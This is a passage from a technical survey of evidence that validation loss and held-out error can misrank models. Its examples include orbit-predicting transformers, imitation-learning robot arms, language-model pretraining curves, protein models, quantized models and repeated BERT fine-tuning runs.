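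Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up quickly when a model continued from its own predictions. To address this, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the model more robust. They also varied how many past positions the model could use.

Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction. If r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is the time between observations, then

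rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path toward the sun. The acceleration aₜ has size GM/r², where M is the sun's mass and r is the planet's distance from the sun. In these simulations GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, so the bend is 0.04 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 2. With more positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and follow it.

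To see which method the models used, the researchers tried to read the relevant quantities from the activations with linear formulas.

| Positions the model can use | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's shape and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The short-context model encodes the force almost perfectly, and the long-context model does the same for the ellipse. The long-context model also had lower prediction error, which the researchers attribute to its greater resistance to noise, since it can average over many positions. A developer choosing by held-out error would therefore pick the model that fits the ellipse.

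Liu and colleagues read the activations without changing them, so their results, unlike the position edits in the taxi model, do not show that either model uses the quantities it encodes. Their task is also easier than the 2025 one. Every planet orbits a sun of the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. In the 2025 data, the suns' masses varied tenfold, so a model would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a new sun pulls, and limiting the context to two would not work.

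A model that fits ellipses may have the target capability. For one planet and one sun, Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses exactly, so fitting an ellipse and applying Newton's law give the same orbit when the measurements are exact. If the target capability is predicting undisturbed orbits, the ellipse-fitting model has it and is the better of the two, although both models have valid internal solutions.

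If the target capability is working out how a planet will respond to a new force, the two methods should behave differently when a passing object knocks a planet off course. A model that uses only the last two positions could follow the new path almost immediately, while a model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for some time. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian model to generalize better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. A behavioral probe with disturbed orbits would test it, while the ellipse-fitting model would keep scoring better on held-out undisturbed orbits, however many were included.

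## Robot arms trained on demonstrations

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a network learns to predict the person's next action from the camera images and joint positions. The trained network, called a policy, then controls the robot by itself. Its predictions become the robot's movements, which change what the cameras show next, whereas a model that predicts orbits has no effect on the planets. Developers can compute the policy's loss on held-out demonstrations.

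Measuring validation loss on demonstrations resembles teacher forcing, because every prediction starts from a situation that the demonstrator reached. On the robot, a small mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that makes a mistake with probability ε in situations from the demonstrations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own.

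Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step, ε, is 0.001 and the task takes T = 500 steps. On held-out demonstrations, the policy averages half a mistake per task. When it runs on its own, if it gets every step wrong after its first mistake, the average is about 107. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the policy run, asks an expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, and retrains it on the answers. If mistakes are easy to recover from, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, but an expert has to keep labeling new situations.

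Small differences between checkpoints can grow over a long run. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) found that training updates that barely changed the loss caused sharp swings in how well a policy performed over long runs. Averaging the network's weights over many updates reduced the swings.

### Better predictions, worse control

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested choosing checkpoints by validation loss. They took checkpoints from throughout training and ran each one 50 times on simulated robot arms. When the task was to place a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of trials, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. When two arms had to pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. Taking the highest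 of many noisy scores exaggerates the best checkpoint's success rate, but not nearly enough to explain these gaps.

Validation loss was lowest fairly early in training, but the policies' success rate kept improving long after the loss had begun to rise. The policies output a probability distribution over actions, so growing overconfidence may explain part of the rise.

A policy can also lower its held-out loss through a shortcut that works only on demonstrations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a policy that learns from a driver waiting at a red light. If a recording has 300 frames of braking and then 200 of accelerating, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when the driver sets off. On the road, the policy repeats its own previous action, so the car never sets off.

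A policy can work out its previous action if its input includes earlier frames. Several studies had already reported that adding these frames improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but made control worse. Wen and colleagues tested whether policies copied their previous actions in six simulated control tasks, with joint speeds removed from the input. Earlier frames helped in five of the six tasks, since they contain information about speed. But in all six, previous actions predicted the policies' next actions better than they predicted the expert's. Some policies trained to make a robot run never started moving.

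To discourage copying, the researchers trained each policy against a second network that learned to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. The second network also received the correct next action, so that training would not push the policy to discard information it needed for its own prediction. On a one-legged hopping robot, this raised the error on test demonstrations more than tenfold, while the reward, a measure of how well the robot did the task, rose from 293 to 683. A developer choosing by test error would have kept the copying policy. Limiting how much information the features could carry raised the reward further, to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The method did not yet significantly improve performance on image inputs.

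Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named a related problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In model-based reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict how a system will respond to each action, and a controller uses those predictions to choose actions that should earn the most reward. Objective mismatch means that the network is trained to predict accurately, while the developers want good control. The network may use much of its capacity on situations that the controller never encounters.

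The researchers compared prediction with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that better predicted expert runs tended to get more reward, but there was no clear trend on data covering the full range of situations. The researchers also searched for changes to one cart model's last layer that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood on validation data improved slightly. This shows that a model can predict well and still lead to bad control, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training causes this, because the researchers searched for the failure deliberately.

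Giving more weight to training examples close to the best path helped the cart models when data was scarce. But this requires knowing the best path in advance.

### Four types of policy on a real arm

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared measures on held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 trials on a real robot arm, the inexpensive SO-101. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. Cowling collected 225 demonstrations, held out 25, and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones. Most of the 82 checkpoints had ten trials, one for each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

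The study covers four types of policy. ACT, a transformer trained from scratch, predicts the next 100 actions directly. Diffusion Policy, also trained from scratch, starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a sequence of actions. SmolVLA and π0.5 each combine a pretrained model of images and language with a network that works similarly to Diffusion Policy. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on two versions of the demonstrations, one as recorded and one without the idle seconds before the operator first moved.

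The four types have different training losses, so Cowling also computed an action error for all of them. This is the average difference between the joint positions the policy outputs and those in the demonstration, over the steps the robot would carry out before the policy predicts again.

For every type, more demonstrations lowered the action error and raised success. The table shows rank correlations between error and success. To find out what the number of demonstrations could explain on its own, Cowling simulated trials in which all checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations had the same chance of success. The last column compares only checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations. These checkpoints differ mainly in their random seeds.

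| Policy | Error and success | Expected from number of demonstrations | Same demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, as recorded | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Within a type, action error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, which developers already know. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero, partly because ten trials are a rough measure. The companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), reports that two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of two successes out of ten. For ACT and π0.5, there may also have been no real differences between seeds to predict.

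SmolVLA's results varied between random seeds by more than chance would explain. With 200 demonstrations, the four seeds produced models that began to move the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 trials, although their action errors differed by only about 1%.

Action error was misleading for comparing types. With 200 demonstrations, error and success had a rank correlation of +0.90 across the five rows of the table, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy trained on the demonstrations as recorded had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

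Part of this reversal comes from how the error is computed. Predictions get worse further into the future, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over only 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more fairly because both use 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. The exact ranking of the five policies matters less, because they were tested on only one task, with one arm and one operator.

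### An arm that never starts

These results occurred mainly because some policies never moved the arm from its resting position. The table shows counts from Cowling's companion study, summed over all amounts of training data.

| Policy | Trials | Arm started | Successes | Success after starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 200 | 102 | 51% |
| π0.5 | 200 | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 106 | 56 | 53% |
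| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 150 | 135 | 49 | 36% |
| Diffusion Policy, as recorded | 110 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Held-out demonstrations can't contain a failure in which the arm never starts moving, because the operator always moved it eventually. In a typical recording, the arm stays still for the first 2.8 seconds, so the correct prediction during that time is no movement. If a policy predicts no movement on the robot, the arm stays still, the next image looks the same, and the policy predicts no movement again. In a recording, the operator moves the arm whatever the policy predicts, and from then on the policy receives images of an arm already on its way to the ball.

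A rough calculation shows how little this failure can add to the error. Each Diffusion Policy prediction covers 24 steps, and a recording has 514 frames on average. Suppose a policy predicts no movement in every frame before the operator starts, and predicts perfectly afterwards. Its only errors are in the last 23 frames before the start, where its predictions extend past the start. The wrongly predicted steps make up about 2% of all the steps scored, and the arm has not moved far in them.

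Removing the idle seconds from the training data largely fixed the problem. In four matched comparisons, Diffusion Policy's successes rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. The new policies looked slightly worse than the old ones on their own held-out recordings, although those recordings no longer had the easy idle frames. Cowling also retrained a policy on the original recordings and tested it alongside the new policies. It failed to start in 9 of 10 trials, so a change in the robot between test days is unlikely to explain the improvement.

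It is less clear why ACT and π0.5 always started moving after training on the same idle frames. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, so from the resting position most of its training targets include some movement. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, and many of their targets include no movement. But π0.5 also predicts 1.6 seconds ahead, so prediction length can't be the whole explanation.

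Lighting also affected the results, because the room was dimmer during the trials than during the recordings. In brighter light, the same Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2, while SmolVLA improved only from 32 to 36. Demonstrations recorded in bright light could not have shown this effect either.

Weight averaging, which helped in Block and colleagues' experiments, gave mixed results on the arm. Two Diffusion Policy models retrained with averaging on the original recordings started in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 without it. Averaging made no clear difference to π0.5 or to Diffusion Policy trained without the idle frames. With only two pairs of models, the improvement in starting could be ordinary variation between training runs. Whatever the cause, the improvement did not show up in action error, which differed by at most 1.5% between paired models.

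For SmolVLA, action error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18), but strongly with success in the trials where it did (−0.81). With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of those trials and π0.5 in 73%, consistent with their nearly equal action errors. However, the −0.81 correlation covers all five amounts of training data, so the number of demonstrations may also explain much of it.

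Cowling recommends reporting separately how often the arm starts and how often it succeeds after starting. The companion study divides trials further, into reaching the ball, carrying it and delivering it. When trained on 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in at least 37 of 40 trials at each dataset size but carried it in only 28 to 31, so most of its remaining failures were in grasping.

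### Why the loss of diffusion policies rises

During training, Diffusion Policy's held-out loss rose to 2.8–5.3 times its value at the first saved checkpoint, and SmolVLA's rose to 2.0–2.9 times. Action error stayed roughly level with few demonstrations and fell with many. With 200 demonstrations, it fell by 29% for Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings and by 12% for SmolVLA.

The loss and the action error measure different things. To train a diffusion policy, the software adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and the network predicts the noise. The loss is the mean squared error of this prediction, averaged over noise levels from light to heavy. SmolVLA's loss is similar, except that its network predicts the direction back to the original actions. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, and the action error measures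 only the final result.

With long training on a few demonstrations, the network learns to pull any noisy input toward actions from its training data. Suppose the correct action in a held-out frame is to turn a joint by 10 degrees, and the closest training action is 11 degrees. The software adds light noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, which happens to change the 10 to 10.2. In units of the standard deviation, the noise is +1. A network that assumes the original was 11 computes the noise as

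(10.2 − 11) / 0.2 = −4

and has a squared error of 25. Predicting no noise at all would give a squared error of only 1. Yet the memorizing network's final action, 11 degrees, is only one degree off. An earlier checkpoint could have a much lower loss here and still produce a worse action.

Early stopping on held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run at its first saved checkpoint, after 10% of training. Action error at that checkpoint was up to 41% higher than at the end of training. ACT's loss is itself an error in the predicted actions, so its held-out loss and action error agreed.

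Action error therefore seems the better guide to when to stop training a diffusion policy. But Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so the study does not show whether success rose as action error fell during training. Loss on the training demonstrations was a poor guide to success. Policies trained on 12 demonstrations had the lowest training loss and succeeded least often, so for ACT, higher training loss went with more success (a correlation of +0.86).

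### Scoring only the critical moments

Action error also counts harmless differences. A robot can lift a bottle a little higher than the demonstrator did and still succeed, but its gripper has to close in the right place. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores only the parts of a demonstration where precision matters, such as grasping or inserting an object. To mark these parts, it uses an AI agent that can interpret video. The measure also smooths overlapping predictions, as the robot's software would, and allows for small differences in timing.

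The researchers tested critical-interval error on 27 simulated policies that differed in design, size and training. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. Using only the critical parts, without the other adjustments, improved the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. The policy with the lowest critical-interval error had the highest success rate, while the policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower.

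The benefit depended on how the policies differed. Across checkpoints from a single training run, ordinary error and critical-interval error both ranked the policies perfectly. When the policies differed in the amount of training data, ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, so policies with lower error tended to do worse, while critical-interval error had a correlation of −0.70. On Cowling's arm, by contrast, ordinary action error fell and success rose as the number of demonstrations grew. Developers therefore can't assume that ordinary error will rank policies correctly, even when the policies differ only in their amount of data.

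Results on real robots were mixed. Each comparison had only four policies, very few for a rank correlation. When the same people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, the new measure ranked policies at least as well as ordinary error in all four comparisons. When different people had recorded them, it did better on folding a towel but no better on unplugging a cable, and it did worse in one cable comparison. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to differences in the demonstrators' styles, since a policy can count as wrong under this measure because it moves differently from the new demonstrator.

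Critical-interval error would probably not detect an arm that never starts, because it is still measured in situations that a demonstrator reached and excludes the idle frames. Cowling proposes a separate test: show each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, when the arm is at rest, and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Cowling has not yet tested whether this predicts how often the real arm starts.

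## Pretraining loss as a predictor of later performance

Cowling's robot policies were so similar that held-out error could not distinguish between those trained on the same demonstrations. Language models are often easier to distinguish by their pretraining loss, because researchers often compare models that differ enormously in size and data. Across these wide differences, models with lower loss usually do better on most tasks.

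### One curve for many training runs

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied how to pretrain language models when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion tokens of fresh text, which they extended by repeating it or by having another language model paraphrase it. They plotted each model's downstream performance, meaning its results on tasks other than predicting the training text, against its loss on held-out documents.

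All the runs fell on a single curve relating loss to score, whatever their size and whether they used repetition or paraphrases. Each individual task, such as reading comprehension or choosing a sentence's ending, had its own curve. Once the researchers knew a model's loss, knowing how they had trained it barely improved their prediction of its score.

The conditions helped loss predict later performance. The models shared one design, and their training and held-out text came from one corpus. The researchers also chose the learning rate and regularization strength to minimize validation loss, which probably excluded overconfident models whose loss rises while their accuracy improves. On harder tests, such as grade-school mathematics and programming, models this small score close to chance, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. But a worked solution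 consists largely of ordinary words and numbers copied from the question, so its loss can fall long before a model can solve the problem.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls this pattern "perplexity-capability correspondence". It cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which the pattern held across sizes, training settings, architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. The recall results are an exception. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained all their models on the same text, but Kimi Delta Attention had lower loss and weaker recall than the attention model.

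The relationship is also looser among models with similar losses. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compares eight models with 150 million parameters, each trained for many passes over the same 75 million tokens. Seven of them trained on examples altered by replacing some input tokens at random, reversing some texts, or using a later token as the target instead of the next one. Of the five tasks in the average, the table includes PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and COPA, which tests reasoning about cause and effect.

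| Alteration | Validation loss (nats) | Average accuracy | PIQA | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random tokens, reversal, later targets | 3.792 | 42.9% | 53.2% | 58% |
| Reversal, later targets | 3.824 | 42.1% | 52.3% | 55% |
| 15% random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5% | 57.6% | 54% |
| Later targets | 3.870 | 43.3% | 53.8% | 60% |
| 15% random tokens, reversal | 3.884 | 41.2% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 15% random tokens, later targets | 3.909 | 41.2% | 52.8% | 52% |
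| Reversal | 3.910 | 42.5% | 54.0% | 56% |
| None | 4.000 | 41.0% | 56.0% | 50% |

All seven altered versions had lower loss and higher average accuracy than the ordinary model. The rank correlation between loss and average accuracy was −0.59 across all eight models, but only −0.38 among the seven altered versions. On PIQA, six of the seven did worse than the ordinary model.

The accuracy differences are uncertain. COPA has only 100 questions, so its scores can vary by about five points either way by chance, and COPA accounts for 2.0 of the 2.3 points by which the most accurate model beat the ordinary one. The researchers had also dropped five other tests that could not distinguish between models of this size. The results support using the loss as a rough guide, but not to choose between two models 0.05 nats apart.

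### How many tasks follow the curve

Averaging over tasks makes the relationship between pretraining loss and performance look more regular than it is for any single task. If each task's score varies by 5 points through chance, the average over 46 independent tasks varies by only 5/√46, or about 0.7 points. The average also hides exceptions. If 45 tasks improve by 10 points and one gets worse by 20, the average still rises by 9.3. A single skill has little weight in this average, just as it does in the mean loss.

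*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that Owen (2024) found predictable S-shaped curves on the benchmarks MMLU and BBH. Both benchmarks combine many separate tests, so a smooth curve for the overall score does not imply a smooth curve for each test.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at the parts. They reexamined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and asked how many followed a simple curve such as

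score = a · e^(cL) + b

where L is the validation loss and a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. Researchers who know these constants from small models can predict the score of a larger one from its expected loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted such a curve closely. On others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend. Some tasks had a breakthrough, where scores stayed low and then rose steeply.

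Loss can still be informative about the other 61%. On a breakthrough task, lower loss still goes with higher scores, but results from small models don't show when the rise will come. Some irregularities also came from the experimental setup. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but it did show one in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range. On CommonsenseQA, the second set had a clean curve, while Gadre and colleagues' scores moved both up and down. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

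The choice of held-out text also affects how loss relates to later performance. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a passage's ending, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the held-out text reversed which training collection looked better. A model's loss on code partly reflects its skill at predicting code, which has little to do with either test.

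Measuring the loss on the task's own answers avoids some of these problems. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this method requires a closed set of answers, and that a lower loss on them may not mean better performance. The paper also notes that researchers had not tested earlier forecasting methods on demanding reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

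### Equal loss, different ability

A stricter test is to hold the loss fixed and see whether ability still varies. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach and could train many models almost to that point. The models predicted a hidden token from the tokens on both sides.

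One dataset came from a random grammar, which builds sentences from nested phrases. The downstream tasks were to identify what kind of phrase occupied a certain place in the sentence. To test what pretraining had taught a network, the researchers froze it and trained only a linear classifier on its activations. They found three ways to change the accuracy without changing the pretraining loss much.

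Training the network after its loss had levelled off continued to raise accuracy. Using a larger network improved accuracy by up to 6.9 percentage points at the same loss. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a network with 235 million parameters on an extra objective designed to damage its downstream performance without changing its predictions. The lowest possible loss on this dataset is 3.196 nats.

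| Source of the classifier's input | Pretraining loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network trained to do badly downstream | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

In the last row, the classifier received the exact probabilities of the hidden tokens instead of a network's activations. A large enough transformer could store these probabilities in a lookup table and reach the lowest possible loss, but it would be the least useful of the three for these tasks. A model can therefore predict tokens accurately without producing activations from which a simple classifier can recover the structure of a sentence.

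### Flat and sharp minima

What separated the equal-loss networks was the flatness of the loss around their parameters. Near a minimum, the loss may rise slowly or steeply as the parameters change. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its trace, Tr(H), adds up the curvature along every parameter. If random noise with variance s² shifts each parameter, the loss rises on average by about

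½ s² Tr(H)

On a third task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the damaged network had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The two networks start with equal losses, but with s = 0.05, noise would raise the ordinary network's loss by 0.010 nats and the damaged network's by 0.024.

The other two methods showed the same pattern. With longer training, the trace fell as accuracy rose. Among networks with nearly equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as network size increased. To make that comparison fair, the researchers treated each small network as a special case of a large one. This also suggests that size helps because a larger network has all the solutions of a smaller one, plus others that may be flatter.

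Liu and colleagues also explain why training moves toward flat solutions. Each update uses a small random batch of text. Even a perfect model can't predict every token with certainty, so its updates never shrink to zero and the parameters keep jittering around the minimum. They prove that, with very small steps, this jitter makes the parameters drift along the set of equally good solutions toward a smaller trace. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent starting from a perfect solution, but the experiments used the AdamW optimizer.

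They then use a small example to show why a flat solution might be more useful. Each training sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with one bracket hidden. A model can count the visible brackets and fill in whichever kind is missing, or it can combine many random features whose errors cancel. Both solutions have zero loss. For a simplified one-layer transformer, the flattest solution is to count the brackets, and this solution transfers to counting the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets.

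The evidence linking flatness to ability in trained networks is correlational and comes from simplified text. Models trained on natural text are rarely close enough to their lowest possible loss for a clean comparison. The damaged network shows that ability can vary at equal loss, but not that ordinary training often produces such a large difference.

### Choosing a checkpoint by free energy

If both loss and flatness matter, a developer needs a way to weigh one against the other. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose using free energy, which is low when many parameter settings near a checkpoint have low loss. It is approximately nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss, and λ is the complexity, which is lower in broader, flatter regions. Carroll and colleagues used the same formula to weigh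 a solution's loss against its complexity.

The developer usually wants to fine-tune the checkpoint on a different task, whose data may not exist yet. Munn and Wei prove that the pretraining loss and complexity set an upper bound on the free energy for the new task, provided that pretraining covers every kind of example the task contains. Suppose checkpoint A has a loss lower by ΔL, while checkpoint B has a complexity lower by Δλ. Their criterion prefers B, despite its higher loss, when

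m / ln m < Δλ / (M · ΔL)

Here m is the number of fine-tuning examples, and M is the largest factor by which any example is more common in the new task than in pretraining. If ΔL is 0.01, Δλ is 20 and M is 2, the criterion selects the simpler checkpoint for tasks with up to about 9,100 examples. If M is 10, the limit drops to about 1,500. Above the limit, the criterion selects the checkpoint with the lower loss.

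Munn and Wei tested free energy on small image classifiers, pretraining them on 64 kinds of object and fine-tuning them on 20 new ones. The training losses were often nearly identical, so they couldn't be used to predict which classifier would adapt best. Free energy had a correlation of −0.82 with accuracy after fine-tuning, and −0.89 when there were only five examples of each new object. Two competing measures of the classifiers' internal features had correlations of −0.77 and −0.63 in the first test, but only −0.44 and −0.19 in the five-example test.

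Many of these checkpoints had similar losses, so the experiments provide little evidence for the stronger prediction that a checkpoint with a clearly higher loss can be the better choice. Free energy is also hard to compute for models with billions of parameters, and rescaling a network's parameters can change its free energy without changing its outputs.

### Protein models

Protein language models show a mismatch between loss and ability on natural data. A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, so a model can learn to predict the next amino acid as it would the next word. Biologists want to know a protein's fitness, meaning how well it does its job, and how mutations change it. In zero-shot prediction, researchers give the model no fitness measurements and check whether it assigns higher probability to the variants that work better in the laboratory.

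In *ProGen2*, Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues (2022) trained models of four sizes. The table shows each model's perplexity on two held-out sets and the average rank correlation between the probability it assigns to a protein and the protein's measured fitness, mostly for single mutations. The harder set contains proteins less similar to those in the training data.

| Parameters | Perplexity, easier set | Perplexity, harder set | Correlation with fitness |
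|---|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12.9 | 15.0 | 0.456 |
| 764 million | 11.2 | 14.3 | 0.505 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.1 | 14.4 | 0.485 |
| 6.4 billion | 9.9 | 13.9 | 0.476 |

On the easier set, perplexity improved with every increase in size, while fitness prediction peaked at 764 million parameters. On the harder set, perplexity got slightly worse between 764 million and 2.7 billion. The 764-million row combines results from two models of the same size, and the one with the fitness score had a longer context and more training steps. These differences could explain part of the peak, but not the decline in fitness prediction from 2.7 to 6.4 billion.

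Nijkamp and colleagues suggest that the larger models learned the training data too faithfully. Protein databases reflect evolutionary history and biologists' choices about what to sequence, as well as fitness. Suppose two proteins work equally well, but the database contains ten times as many close relatives of the first. A model that matched the database perfectly might give the first ten times the probability, a difference of 2.3 nats unrelated to fitness. A smaller model can't reproduce all these imbalances and may learn mainly the patterns that matter for function.

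The argument applies best to well-studied proteins with one or two mutations. For variants further from any natural protein, larger models often did better. On the protein GB1, a score for finding the best variants rose from 0.01 in the two smaller models to 0.24 and then 0.85 in the larger ones. But on another, chorismate mutase, the score again peaked at 764 million parameters. Training on data that looked more relevant didn't help either. A model trained only on antibodies predicted antibody binding with a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.40 to 0.44 for the general models.

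Later work hasn't settled the question. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) found no comprehensive earlier study of how fitness prediction changes with the amount of training data. *Protein Language Model Zero-Shot Fitness Predictions are Improved by Inference-only Dropout* (2025) reports that randomly removing parts of the input's representation and averaging the results gave better predictions than the raw probabilities of ESM2, another protein model, at every model size. The gain was most striking at 35 million parameters. If the method worked by correcting overfitting, we might expect large models to benefit most.

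Researchers also disagree about which test to use. *PFMBench* (2025) reports that zero-shot scores on ProteinGym, a standard collection of fitness measurements, did not correlate with models' results after supervised training on other protein tasks. A model that does badly at zero-shot fitness prediction may therefore still be a good starting point for further training.

Perplexity is more useful when researchers measure it on the protein they care about. *One Protein Is All You Need* (2024) describes a method that briefly trains a model on a single protein's sequence before making a prediction about that protein. This lowers perplexity on the protein and improves predictions of its fitness and three-dimensional structure. On 18 difficult proteins, the average structure score of the ESMFold model rose from 0.46 to 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. Seven predictions improved significantly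 and two got moderately worse. For structures, the method keeps the training step at which the model is most confident, when a confidence estimate is available, rather than simply the step with the lowest perplexity.

### Compressed models

Models with the same rise in perplexity can also be damaged to very different degrees. *Saying, Not Knowing* compares compressed models on 429 rare words. In one probe, the model writes sentences containing a given word, and in the other, it defines the word. The table shows two models before and after compression to about 2.6 bits per weight.

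| Model | Rise in perplexity | Used the word | Defined it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% |

Compression raised the two models' losses by similar amounts, 0.39 and 0.37 nats, but Granite lost 43.6% of the definitions it had previously got right and Qwen lost 3.6%. Before compression, Granite correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it answered that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, but still wrote a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". The first probe supplies the word, so a model can pass it without being able to define it.

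The perplexity figures come from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. A typical word on the list occurs about once in five million words of English. The usual WikiText-2 test set has only about 245,000 words, so most of the rare words probably never appear in it.

The two models differ in design and size, and size seems to matter most. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same tokenizer as the 7B model, lost 67% of its definitions. Word rarity also matters. When the researchers compressed a 350-million-parameter Granite model slightly less severely, it lost 47% of its definitions of rare words but only 3% of its definitions of common words, and the 3% loss is well within chance.

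Perplexity identifies a completely broken model. For Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from 9 to 21,797 at the strongest compression, and the model produced strings of digits and fragments of text. At the next-strongest compression, perplexity rose by only 70% and the model still wrote fluent English, but it had lost 47% of its definitions. Compressed versions of the same Llama model from different providers also gave different results, so the researchers recommend testing each compressed file separately.

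## Networks with equal scores and different internal solutions

Networks can have the same score but different abilities, even when they share an architecture, starting weights and a training set. The difference then lies in their internal solutions, and measuring loss, accuracy or even agreement between their answers can fail to reveal it.

### One hundred BERT models

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same examples from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the random starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples changed between runs. On 9,815 new MNLI examples, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

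The models also mostly gave the same answers. If two models with 84% accuracy made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 72% of examples. On average, pairs of models agreed on 93.1%.

Models trained on MNLI tend to learn a shortcut. They answer that the first sentence implies the second if the second uses only words from the first. HANS tests for this with a set of sentence pairs, and the shortcut gives the right answer for only some of them. For example, it gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the first does not imply the second.

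| Test | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
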